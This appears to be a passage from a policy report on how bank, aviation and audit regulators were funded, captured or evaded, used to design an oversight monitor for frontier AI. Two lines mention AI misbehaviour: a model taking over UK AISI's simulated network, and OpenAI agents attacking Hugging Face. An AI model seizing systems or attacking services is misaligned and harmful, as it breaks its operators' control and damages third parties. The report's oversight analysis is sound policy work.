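The Federal Reserve assigns a dedicated team to each American banking company with $100 billion or more in assets. According to the Fed's 2023 review of its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank, the team meets the bank's managers, sometimes weekly, reads their internal risk reports and compares notes with other supervisors. It also takes part in horizontal examinations, in which supervisors ask several banks the same questions at once so that the Fed can compare them. A smaller bank gets a single contact person and less attention between examinations.

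When examiners find a problem, they send the bank a "matter requiring attention", or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if it is urgent. A bank that doesn't fix the problem can expect an agreement with its supervisor, then a public order, then fines. Examiners also give each bank CAMELS ratings, which score its capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk from 1 (best) to 5, along with an overall score.

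Bank supervisors keep their ratings secret, and a bank may not reveal its own. Publishing a bad rating could cause the run on deposits that supervision is meant to prevent. Secrecy also means outsiders rarely learn whether examiners were lenient until a bank fails. An AI monitor would have less justification for secrecy, because a poor test result might lower a developer's share price but wouldn't bankrupt the company within days.

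Federal law lets examiners of national banks make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers under oath, so they do not have to negotiate for access. It also lets a bank give a supervisor privileged legal documents without losing the privilege against anyone else. A similar clause would address part of AI developers' worry about handing over their secrets.

### Who pays, and who chooses

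Several agencies share the work, and none of the federal ones depends on annual appropriations.

| Supervisor | Whom it supervises | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency | National banks and federal savings banks | Assessments on those banks, mostly by size |
| Federal Reserve | Bank holding companies, and state banks that join the Federal Reserve System | Interest on the bonds it owns; the largest companies also pay an assessment, which goes to the Treasury |
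| Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) | Other state banks | Insurance premiums from nearly all banks |
| State banking departments | Banks with a state charter | Mostly fees from those banks |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Large banks' and many other lenders' treatment of consumers | Transfers from the Federal Reserve |

The FDIC has a financial incentive to be strict that other bank supervisors lack, because its insurance fund pays depositors when a bank fails.

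A bank chooses its main supervisor by choosing its charter, the license under which it operates, and it can change charters later. Until 2011, one option was the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a Treasury agency that oversaw savings banks, or thrifts, which mostly made home loans. Thrifts funded OTS through fees they paid twice a year. Washington Mutual, the largest thrift, paid at least $30 million a year from 2003 to 2008, or 12 to 15% of the agency's revenue, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. That implies total revenue of roughly $200 million to $250 million a year.

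From 2004 on, OTS examiners repeatedly found serious faults in Washington Mutual's lending and risk management and asked for changes. The bank promised to make the changes but did not. OTS took no enforcement action until the bank was losing billions, and it resisted the FDIC's attempts to do its own examination. Washington Mutual collapsed in September 2008 with about $300 billion in assets, the largest bank failure in American history. Senator Carl Levin, who led the investigation, called the relationship between OTS and the bank a "clear conflict of interest", as InvestmentNews' *Chummy OTS blew it on WaMu* reported.

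Lenders could choose their supervisor by changing their charter. In March 2007 Countrywide, then the country's largest mortgage lender, gave up its national bank charter and became a thrift, which moved it from the Comptroller and the Fed to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). Within a year it needed a rescue by Bank of America. OTS accommodated other lenders too. In May 2008 its western regional director let IndyMac, another big mortgage lender, count $18 million that its parent company had just put in as if the money had arrived by the end of March. This kept IndyMac's capital rating at the top level on paper, but the bank failed in July.

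Fees can't fully explain the leniency of the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), because they also fund the Comptroller of the Currency. OTS examiners saw the problems, but the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found them frustrated and demoralized, working under superiors who avoided formal action and treated banks as "constituents". The leniency came from those superiors, who worried about budgets and about losing a large client.

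Congress abolished OTS in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and the other federal supervisors took over its work the following July. The act also stopped a bank under an enforcement order from switching between national and state charters, unless its current supervisor accepts a plan to fix the problem. A bank in good standing can still switch.

### The same sum for AI

Suppose Congress gave an AI monitor a budget of $100 million, a little more than UK AISI now gets, and charged the frontier developers for all of it. The AI figures below are invented, and the last column uses the earlier assumption that an engineer costs $300,000 a year.

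| Arrangement | Largest payer's share | Loss if it left | Engineers the loss would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTS and Washington Mutual | 12–15% | $30 million or more | – |
| Six developers, equal shares | 17% | $16.7 million | 56 |
| Five developers, equal shares | 20% | $20 million | 67 |
| Five developers, charged by size, the largest paying 40% | 40% | $40 million | 133 |

Every version leaves the monitor more dependent on one company than OTS was. Bringing the largest share below 12% would take at least nine companies paying equal shares, and the United States has fewer than nine frontier developers. Charging cloud providers and chipmakers as well would spread the cost, though several of them are developers or large investors in developers.

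Relying on one firm for a large share of its fees is much less of a problem for a regulator if the firm cannot switch to another. Constellation runs about a fifth of American reactors and pays the NRC a correspondingly large share of its fees, but it has no other nuclear regulator to choose. An assessment on developers could therefore safely fund an AI monitor if Congress created only one monitor, fixed its budget, and divided the bill among the remaining developers when one merged or failed. Letting developers choose among competing licensed auditors would recreate the weakness that ruined OTS.

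### Testing whether examiners go easy

Outsiders can seldom tell whether a supervisor is lenient, because they don't know how a stricter one would have judged the same company. State-chartered banks are an exception. A state examiner and a federal one, from the Fed or the FDIC, take turns to examine them every 12 or 18 months. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this rotation as a natural experiment. The law sets the schedule, so neither the bank nor the supervisor picks who comes next, and any steady difference between the ratings must come from the supervisors. The sample covered banks with assets under $10 billion and ratings of 3 or better from 1996 to 2010, and the result also held when weaker banks were included, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*

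Federal examiners lowered banks' ratings about twice as often as state examiners, as Agarwal and colleagues had already found in the 2012 version. State examiners partly reversed this by raising ratings more often. In states with more lenient examiners, more banks failed and fewer repaid their federal bailout money. This suggests that the federal examiners were right, although a weak local economy could produce both lenient supervisors and failing banks. The study found no sign that state examiners were trying to get jobs in the industry. They seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and some had fewer resources.

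Officials who see AI companies as national champions in a race with China have a similar motive, and the US Center's mandate practically requires it. The rotation is worth copying. If UK AISI and an American monitor tested some of the same models with the same token budget, a consistent gap between their scores would be hard to dismiss.

#### The revolving door

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected the online CVs of more than 35,000 current and former bank regulators. The economist John Cochrane (2014) noted that about 10% of them moved between regulators and industry in a year, and that this flow had doubled since the financial crisis.

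More people left bank regulators when enforcement was intense, though even more joined them at such times. If examiners went easy on banks in exchange for jobs, one would expect banks to hire more of them where enforcement was slack. Lucca and colleagues concluded that the pattern fits "regulatory schooling", in which banks pay for people who know the rules and want them most when breaking the rules is expensive. This is less sinister than trading leniency for jobs, but it does give regulators a reason to like complicated rules.

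The study's data are incomplete because people choose whether to post a CV, and a count of enforcement actions excludes orders that a friendly examiner never wrote. The study shows that trading leniency for jobs isn't the main pattern, but it doesn't rule out individual cases.

It also found that newer recruits were leaving bank regulation sooner, and that the best-educated left soonest. Rules against the revolving door could make this problem worse. Of the people who started work in bank regulation in 1988, 88% were still there three years later, compared with 64% of those who started in 2008, according to Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight*.

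#### Deference at the New York Fed

The New York Fed supervises many of the largest banks. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, invited David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to study what it had missed before the financial crisis. Beim (2014) described the project to the Senate. For the study, he interviewed Fed staff and reported that many thought supervisors had shown "excessive deference to banks", which made them slow to find problems and press for solutions. A footnote quoted one supervisor as saying, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officers asked Beim to remove the quotation, and he refused, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014).

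Beim's evidence comes from interviews at one institution, so it can't show how common deference was or what harm it did. But the staff were describing their own employer to a consultant it had hired, and their explanations for the deference didn't depend on fees or job offers. Beim recommended hiring experts who would speak up. The New York Fed hired some, including Carmen Segarra, whom it stationed at Goldman Sachs in 2011 and dismissed seven months later. Segarra had concluded that Goldman lacked a proper policy on conflicts of interest, and had secretly recorded colleagues urging her to soften the finding. The New York Fed denied that this was why it dismissed her.

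### Silicon Valley Bank

The Fed does not depend on fees from the banks it supervises, and it had all the access it needed at Silicon Valley Bank, but it still acted too slowly before the bank failed on March 10, 2023. The bank's assets had tripled in two years, and it had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose in 2022.

Examiners gave the bank an overall rating of 2, satisfactory, every year from 2017 to 2021, and a 1, the best possible, for liquidity, its ability to pay depositors on demand. They lowered the overall rating to 3 in August 2022 but never lowered the rating for market risk, which covers losses from changing interest rates. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors. Thirteen concerned computer systems and data, six concerned liquidity, and only one, sent in November 2022, concerned its interest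 rate models.

A new, larger team had taken over in 2021, when the bank passed $100 billion in assets, and soon saw that its managers were not controlling its risks. That autumn the team considered rating the bank's governance as deficient. Fed staff decided they did not yet have enough support, since the previous team had called the bank satisfactory only months before, and the downgrade did not come until the following August. Seven months after that, the agreement that would have committed the bank to fixing its problems was still a draft. Meanwhile, the Fed's head office rated the San Francisco Fed's supervision of large banks "Effective" in 2021 and "Strong" in 2022. A ten-month delay like the one before the downgrade would span several generations of frontier models.

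The Fed's 2023 review, led by its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, blamed the delay partly on the period before he arrived. Staff said they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting. Between 2016 and 2022, the Fed's supervisory staff also fell by 3% while the banking industry's assets grew by 37%. At the end of 2022, the team supervising the bank had 15 of its 20 approved members.

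Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, commissioned a new review from an outside firm, Starling. Bowman announced its preliminary findings in September 2026 but did not release the full report, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026). Starling found that supervisors knew or should have known of the weaknesses by March 2022, and blamed a longstanding "culture of risk aversion" in which some staff thought it safer to do nothing until they were certain. Starling cleared the 2018 changes to banking rules and Barr's predecessor, Randal Quarles. Three months earlier, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) had published a letter from senators objecting that Starling appeared to have close ties to Quarles.

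Neither reviewer was neutral. Barr was examining an institution he had led during the bank's last eight months, and he had no reason to protect Quarles. His review deserves more weight for now because the Fed published the evidence with it. Both reviews found that staff saw the weaknesses but were more afraid of being wrong than of being late. Beim found the same problem at the New York Fed in 2009, calling its culture "too risk-averse to respond quickly". An AI monitor could reduce that fear by setting thresholds in advance, so that a score above the threshold triggers a warning without anyone having to decide to raise it.

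### Pay, cooling-off and rotation

In 1989, during the savings and loan crisis, Congress exempted the federal bank supervisors from the civil service pay scale and told them to keep their pay comparable with one another so that they would not poach each other's staff. The ordinary scale tops out just under $200,000 in 2026. An AI monitor would need at least the same exemption, and would still pay far less than AI companies. It could offer the chance to work on every developer's models, which is what attracts people to UK AISI.

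A 2004 law bars senior examiners from working for a bank, as employees or consultants, for one year after they leave if they had lead responsibility for that bank for at least two of their last 12 months in the job. The law followed a Senate investigation that found Riggs Bank in Washington had helped the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet hide money. The official who had run the Comptroller's examinations of Riggs had by then taken a senior job at the bank. In 2016 the Fed extended the bar to more of its supervisory staff and also stopped former officers from representing banks before it for a year.

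An examiner may join a rival of the bank they examined the day after leaving the regulator. Sheila Bair, who ran the FDIC during the crisis, wanted to ban regulators for life from working for any institution they had regulated, according to PBS. Seru and his co-authors replied that the revolving door was not in itself to blame for weak regulation.

Even the one-year bar would be much stricter in AI than in banking. An examiner barred from one bank can still work at thousands of others, but a tester who has worked on models from all five leading developers would be shut out of most of the field. Many good candidates would turn down the job for that reason. The government could pay testers for the year they have to wait. That might cost $200,000 a person, which is small compared with the value of knowing that nobody is testing a model while negotiating a job with its maker.

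The Comptroller and the Fed also rotate the lead supervisors of large banks, generally every five years, for the same reason that the NRC moves its inspectors. But a new team needs time to learn the company and may hesitate to overrule the last one, as happened at Silicon Valley Bank. Changing only part of a team at a time would help.

### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

The Dodd-Frank Act also created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Its sponsors expected opposition and tried to protect the Bureau by letting it get its money without asking Congress each year. The director decides how much the Bureau reasonably needs, and the Fed must transfer that amount from its "combined earnings", up to a cap. The arrangement survived years of attempts by House Republicans to end it, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 2024. But Congress can change the law, and in July 2025 a Republican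 majority cut the cap by nearly half.

The design did not account for a director who didn't want the money. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, became the Bureau's acting head in February 2025. The administration halted the Bureau's work and tried to lay off about 90% of its staff, according to the Oregon Attorney General's *AG Wins Court Order Keeping the Consumer Bureau Funded* (2026). In November 2025 the Justice Department concluded that the Fed's "combined earnings" meant its profits after interest costs. The Fed was running at a loss, so Vought reasoned that the Bureau could not lawfully request any money.

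Three federal judges rejected that reading, the last on September 25, 2026, according to National Law Review's *Third District Court Rejects OLC’s Interpretation of CFPB Funding Statute*. Judge Ann Aiken held that earnings meant revenue before expenses. She also held that because the law says the Fed "shall transfer" the amount the director finds necessary, the director must request it. By then Vought had requested money under protest, because earlier court orders required it.

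The Bureau regained its funding but resumed little of its work. GAO reported on December 1, 2026 that the Bureau had closed 83% of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases. Popular Information's *Why the financial industry is running roughshod over American consumers* (2026) reports that the Bureau once averaged about 29 enforcement actions a year but began only one between April 2025 and October 2026, and that it ended in a $1 fine. The Bureau's staff fell from 1,748 to 1,069 by July 2026, and would have fallen further if an appeals court had not blocked the dismissal of nearly two-thirds of the workforce in June (Berry, 2026, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*).

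The Bureau's monitoring suffered too. In the summer of 2026 it stopped publishing consumers' accounts of their complaints, saying the data were often misleading, and declined to answer GAO's questions about the data's reliability, according to FedScoop's *CFPB dodges GAO questions about data reliability, complaint database* (2026). GAO tested the published figures itself and found them good enough to show trends.

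The administration argues that the Bureau had overreached and should concentrate on cases with identifiable victims and measurable losses. A new president is entitled to change an agency's priorities, and some of the dropped cases may have been weak. But Vought told a House panel in July that the Bureau should not "exist in its current form", according to Law360's *'Bind Our Agency'*, which calls into question whether to have the agency at all. Vought has since left, and Mark Paoletta is in charge until the Senate votes on a permanent director.

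Judges could restore the Bureau's funding because the statute requires the transfer of a specific kind of money. They have much less legal basis to intervene when a director closes an examination, because the law lets the director make most choices about whom to examine and how thoroughly. Congress could make an AI monitor's duties easier to enforce by requiring it to test every model above a stated threshold and publish the results within a stated number of days.

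## Aviation: the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board

In aviation, the manufacturer's employees do most of the checking, whereas bank examiners and resident nuclear inspectors work for the government. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the Transportation Department, must approve a new airliner's design before airlines can fly passengers in it, but the law lets the agency delegate the work to qualified outsiders, including the manufacturer's engineers. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

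The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents itself and can demand evidence, but unlike the FAA, it cannot regulate anyone. A small American AI monitor could come to resemble either agency.

### How a company certifies its own aircraft

The FAA has delegated work for more than 50 years because it has too few engineers to check every part of a modern airliner, and the people who design a system usually understand it best. Most foreign authorities do the same, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a report by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities. An AI monitor would have the same reasons to delegate.

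The FAA used to rely heavily on individual engineers, who often worked for the manufacturer but dealt directly with an FAA official. The FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) let the agency authorize whole organizations instead. According to the FAA's *Become an ODA*, a company that wants an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) submits a draft procedures manual, the résumé of the person who will run the program, and a list of proposed members with their qualifications and tasks. If the FAA agrees, the company sets up a separate unit. The company pays the unit's members, but they answer to the FAA when they do its work, according to the law firm Adams and Reese.

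For a new aircraft, the manufacturer writes certification plans that explain how it will show that each system meets the rules. The FAA decides which plans to handle itself and which to leave to the unit. Unit members then examine the tests and calculations and declare whether the system complies. The FAA reviews their package and, if it agrees, issues a type certificate, which approves the design.

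Under this policy, the FAA should handle anything new or critical to safety itself and delegate the routine work. To do that, it has to know which parts are new, and it learns this mostly from the manufacturer.

Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members. The Joint Authorities Technical Review counted 45 staff in the FAA office that oversaw them, including 24 engineers, or about one engineer for every 62 members. Those engineers also did the certification work that the FAA had not delegated to Boeing. Unit members communicated with the FAA through Boeing's managers, which spared the agency many questions but also kept it from hearing some of the members' concerns.

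### The 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with Airbus's new fuel-efficient A320neo. The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail. MCAS relied on one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down in normal flight, and do so again after the pilots had corrected it.

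Boeing also wanted 737 pilots to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. According to notes from a June 2013 staff meeting, the company risked a "greater certification and training impact" if it emphasized that MCAS was a new function. Staff agreed to use the name MCAS inside the company and to describe the software to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. A unit member, whose job was to represent the FAA, approved the plan.

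The House committee's findings show how little of what Boeing knew reached the agency.

| Date | At Boeing | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot takes more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activates unexpectedly, and calls the result "catastrophic" | Nothing |
| June 2013 | Staff decide how to describe MCAS | Briefings that present it as a change to speed trim, active only in limited conditions |
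| December 2015 | A unit member asks whether one faulty sensor could trigger it | Nothing |
| March 2016 | Managers approve a redesign that makes MCAS more powerful at low speed | Hours later, a request to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, which FAA officials approve without knowing of the redesign |
| June 2016 | A unit member questions whether pilots could cope with repeated activation | Nothing |

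Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond to such a fault within four seconds. Four unit members knew about the simulator result, but no rule required them or Boeing to report it. The committee accepted that some of the omissions it found broke no regulation.

Meanwhile, the FAA was delegating more of the certification work. In 2013 it left 28 of 87 tasks to Boeing, or 32%. By November 2016, four months before it certified the MAX, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. At first the FAA reserved the right to review MCAS itself, but late in the process it delegated the final approval to Boeing, according to Insurance Journal (2020). The FAA was right to reserve that review but gave it up without ever seeing a full account of the system.

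On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 set off the MCAS software more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. Poor maintenance contributed, but the pilots' manual did not mention MCAS. On March 10, 2019, another faulty sensor set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people aboard.

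In December 2018, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if its MCAS software was not fixed. It let the planes keep flying because it expected a warning to pilots to contain the risk until April, when Boeing was due to finish a redesign. The FAA made its first detailed analysis of MCAS in January 2019, between the two crashes, The Columbian reported. It grounded the MAX on March 13, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so. Like the NRC at Davis-Besse, the FAA had an estimate of the danger and the power to stop operations, and it decided to wait.

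### Was the FAA captured?

The House committee blamed "regulatory capture". If it was right, the FAA's funding did not cause the capture, because Congress funds the agency, mostly from taxes on tickets and fuel, and manufacturers pay it almost nothing for certification.

The committee cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the unit members who responded said they had felt "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. It also found that FAA managers had deferred to Boeing and overruled their own engineers on lightning protection for the 787 and on a rudder cable problem in the MAX. In an FAA survey that ended in February 2020, 56% of respondents in the certification branch said that outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. However, only a quarter of the wider safety staff replied, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to do so.

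Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety during both crashes, had also moved between the agency and the industry. In 2012, while he was an FAA manager, he and a Boeing official co-chaired a committee whose recommendations led the FAA to expand the ODA program. He then worked for the manufacturers' trade association before returning to the FAA in 2017 to take the safety post.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review was milder. The FAA commissioned it, but its chair, Christopher Hart, had once led the Safety Board. It concluded that heavy delegation does not in itself make aircraft less safe if the FAA oversees it adequately, but found that the agency had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS and too few experienced specialists. Boeing had given information about the software in fragments to disconnected groups. According to the review, FAA staff who fully understood the software would probably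 have seen that the stabilizer could overpower the pilots' controls. The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

The staffing and capture explanations are compatible. Even with the best intentions, 24 engineers would have struggled to question Boeing's account, and managers comfortable with Boeing had little reason to ask for more engineers.

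Boeing denies hiding MCAS, and the House committee acknowledges that some documents Boeing gave the FAA called it new. But in January 2021 the company admitted to the Justice Department that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that sets training requirements. Prosecutors charged only one of them, Mark Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

An AI monitor with a few dozen staff would be tempted to let developers run the evaluations and to check only their reports. It would then depend on developers to tell it what was new, as the FAA did with Boeing. Boeing certified the MAX as the latest version of a design the FAA first approved in 1967, so reviewers concentrated on the parts that Boeing listed as changed. AI developers also release many models as minor updates. GPT-6.2 Astra, whose name suggests a minor update, took over UK AISI's simulated network in about a third of the time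 GPT-6 Astra needed. A monitor has to test each version itself to find out how much has changed.

### The 2020 reforms and the door plug

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change a plane's path without a command from the pilots. The FAA may not delegate approval of a critical design feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. It must also approve each new company employee chosen to do certification work on its behalf and give them an FAA adviser, and it can fine a company that interferes with these employees. FAA managers may no longer earn bonuses for meeting a manufacturer's schedule.

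The FAA has since made its own changes. The office overseeing the program has reported directly to the head of aviation safety since April 2021, according to the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Office* page. Aviation Daily's *FAA Adopts Employee-Protection Policies For ODA Holders* reports that a new policy requires companies to protect unit members from pressure and give them direct lines to the agency.

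On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon, though nobody was seriously injured. Boeing had delivered the plane two months earlier without four bolts that should have held the panel in place. The fault was in manufacturing, not design, so the reforms' new rules on disclosing flight-control systems could not have prevented it. But the FAA also oversees the factories, and the DOT Office of Inspector General (2024) called its oversight of the 737 and 787 production lines "not effective" in an audit, as Flying's *DOT Audit* reported. The FAA accepted all the auditors' recommendations.

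Pressure on unit members also continued. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations that included pushing a unit member to sign off a MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on time, even though the member had found that it did not comply. The law worked to the extent that the FAA found out and acted, but the proposed fine equaled about an hour and a half of Boeing's gross profit in 2018, its best year.

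After the crashes, the FAA took back the job of issuing final airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft. Its own inspectors issued every one from 2019 until September 2025, when the agency let Boeing resume part of that work. The FAA plans to use fewer individual designees and more authorized organizations because managing organizations is "more efficient", according to the trade association NATA's *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025). The 2005 rule was based on the same reasoning. In March 2026 the FAA issued a notice on ethics training for unit members.

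The design reforms have held so far, but few new airliners have gone through certification under them. Factory oversight failed its first serious test.

### The Safety Board

Within a month of the Alaska Airlines accident, the Safety Board reported the missing bolts. In June 2025 it blamed Boeing for not training and supervising its factory workers adequately, and the FAA for ineffective oversight. The Board could criticize the FAA freely because Congress had separated the two agencies.

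Congress created the Safety Board in 1967 and attached it to the new Transportation Department, whose agencies it often had to criticize. The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 separated it from the department in April 1975, about three months after President Ford signed the law. Like the NRC, the Board could start quickly because its staff were already doing the work.

The Board's five members have the same five-year terms, party limit and protection from dismissal as the NRC's commissioners. That protection proved as weak in practice as it did at the NRC. In May 2025, President Trump dismissed the vice chair, Alvin Brown, a Democrat, without publicly giving any of the reasons the law allows.

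Congress funds the Board, which received about $140 million in 2024 and employs a little over 400 people. Its annual appropriation is 14 times the Center's, and it does not charge the companies it investigates. By law, it must send its budget request to Congress and the White House at the same time, so lawmakers know what the Board asked for even if the president's staff propose less. An AI monitor could have the same rule at no cost.

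#### What it can demand

Safety Board investigators may enter an accident site, take and test wreckage, and inspect a company's records and facilities. The Board can subpoena documents and witnesses and ask a federal court to enforce its subpoenas. It cannot fine a company for a safety violation, ground an aircraft or change a rule.

The law also requires the Board to publish its reports and most of its evidence, with protections for trade secrets and cockpit recordings. The transportation secretary must answer the Board's recommendations in writing within 90 days and explain any refusal. Lawyers cannot use the Board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so companies have less reason to dispute the wording. AI developers that fear lawsuits over a bad test result might value the same protection.

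The Safety Board relies on the companies' knowledge. It lets manufacturers, airlines and unions join an investigation as "parties", and their engineers help to establish the facts, but the Board's staff write the analysis. In June 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to information from the door-plug investigation after a Boeing executive discussed unpublished details with reporters. The Board keeps its right to a company's records even if it excludes that company. UK AISI could not exclude a developer and still be sure of testing its models, because it needs the developer's permission to do so.

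Even the Safety Board's legal access has limits. Investigators wanted to know who had removed the door plug at the factory, but Boeing had no record of the work. In March 2024 the Board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told senators that Boeing had still not supplied the names of the team responsible for the doors, and the company handed them over that day. A monitor with a right to see an AI developer's records would also need a law requiring the developer to keep them.

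#### Do its recommendations work?

The Safety Board has issued more than 15,000 recommendations since 1967 and says recipients have adopted more than 80% of them. That figure probably overstates the Board's influence, because the Board itself decides whether a response is acceptable and some recipients would have made the change anyway. It also gives a wording change in a manual the same weight as a new safety system for every railroad.

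Difficult recommendations can take decades to carry out. The Board began calling for automatic systems that stop trains from colliding after a 1969 crash in Connecticut. Congress required them in 2008, after a collision in California killed 25 people, and the railroads finished installing them in 2020. In 2018 the Board recommended cockpit recorders that hold 25 hours of sound. The Alaska Airlines plane had a two-hour recorder, which recorded over the sound of the door plug blowing out because nobody switched it off in time. Congress required the longer recorders four months after the blowout.

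The Board had also warned about the FAA's certification work before the MAX flew. In November 2014, it reported on a 2013 battery fire on a Boeing 787 in Boston. It found that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the worst effects of such a fire, and that the FAA had missed the omission. Over the next two years, the FAA delegated most of the certification work on the MAX to Boeing.

At other times the FAA acts on the Board's recommendations within days. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. On March 11 the Board published urgent recommendations to keep helicopters away from one of the airport's approach paths, and the FAA permanently restricted the helicopter route that week. The Board had the authority of an independent expert body, the public was paying attention, and any official who refused would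 have had to explain that decision if there was another collision.

The same case shows the model's main weakness, which is that the Board mostly investigates accidents and serious incidents. The FAA's data recorded 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when helicopters and airliners came too close to each other near that airport. The Board could have analyzed the data at any time, but it did so only after people had died.

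An AI monitor is supposed to find dangerous abilities before anyone uses them, so Congress could give it the Safety Board's rights to obtain information and publish findings, and apply them whenever a company trains a model above a stated size, as well as after incidents such as the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. Attention from bereaved families and the press discourages companies from obstructing the Safety Board, but a developer that delayed a routine test weeks before an unannounced launch would not face that pressure. The monitor would therefore need penalties for refusing access, even if it had no power over releases.

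## Audit and brokerage overseers paid for by industry, and the proposal to copy them for AI

Two overseers of American finance are private nonprofit corporations with legal powers. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit listed companies, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) polices stockbrokers. Compulsory charges on business fund both, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, supervises them. Neither has to use the civil service pay scale, which makes them attractive models for a body that would need to hire AI engineers. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a FINRA-like body to test frontier models.

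### The accounting board

Companies pay the auditors who check their financial statements. Until 2002 the large American audit firms reviewed one another's work. Deloitte published its last review of Arthur Andersen, a favorable one, at about the time that Enron, an energy company Andersen audited, collapsed in an accounting scandal. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which President Bush signed on July 30, 2002, created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms, set auditing standards and discipline firms that break them. The White House Accord calls for AI companies to hire auditors but doesn't provide for anyone to inspect those auditors.

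The PCAOB re-examines a sample of finished audits and does no audits itself. An AI body built on the same pattern would check other people's evaluations instead of running its own, so it would not be a capability monitor. The PCAOB's funding is more worth copying. Most of the money comes from the companies that must have audits, while the audit firms pay only registration and annual fees (PCAOB, *Accounting Support Fee*). In 2026 the levy on those companies raises $306.0 million of a $362.1 million budget, with $280.3 million from listed companies and $25.7 million from brokers and dealers (Ho 2026, *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*). An audit firm that resents an inspection therefore cannot reduce the budget by leaving. The PCAOB also does not profit from fining firms, because the statute, reproduced on govinfo, sends its fines to a scholarship fund for accounting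 students.

The SEC appoints the PCAOB's five members and approves its budget and rules. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2010, it can also dismiss members without giving a reason. Exactly two of the five must be current or former certified public accountants, according to OpenJurist's *15 USC 7211*, so the profession is always represented but never has a majority. CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026) reported that until 2026 the chair earned $672,676 and the other members $546,891, salaries set that high partly to attract people from the private sector.

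### What KPMG's recruits brought with them

In its 2013 inspections, the PCAOB found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it examined, or 46%, up from 34% the year before. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, wanted better results and hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB official who had worked on the team inspecting KPMG, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019). Sweet copied confidential files before he left the PCAOB in April 2015. On his first day at KPMG, senior partner David Middendorf asked him whether the PCAOB planned to inspect a particular bank's audit. Sweet testified that Middendorf told him the next day to "remember where [your] paycheck came from".

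Cynthia Holder, a PCAOB inspections leader, sent Sweet confidential documents while he was lobbying KPMG to hire her, and she joined the firm that August. After that, the information came from Jeffrey Wada, another inspections leader, who was angry about missing a promotion. Wada was also looking for a job at KPMG when he leaked the information, according to the SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* (2018).

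| When | What leaked | What KPMG did with it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | Sweet's copy of that year's inspection list and the criteria for choosing audits | Told some partners why the PCAOB had picked their audits, and gave the criteria to a consultant who was trying to predict the next year's list |
| March 2016 | The names of 13 clients, which Wada read to Holder over the telephone | Reviewed and revised the files of seven banks |
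| January and February 2017 | A preliminary list, then a final one of 47 clients | Warned some partners and put more staff on two audits that were still under way |

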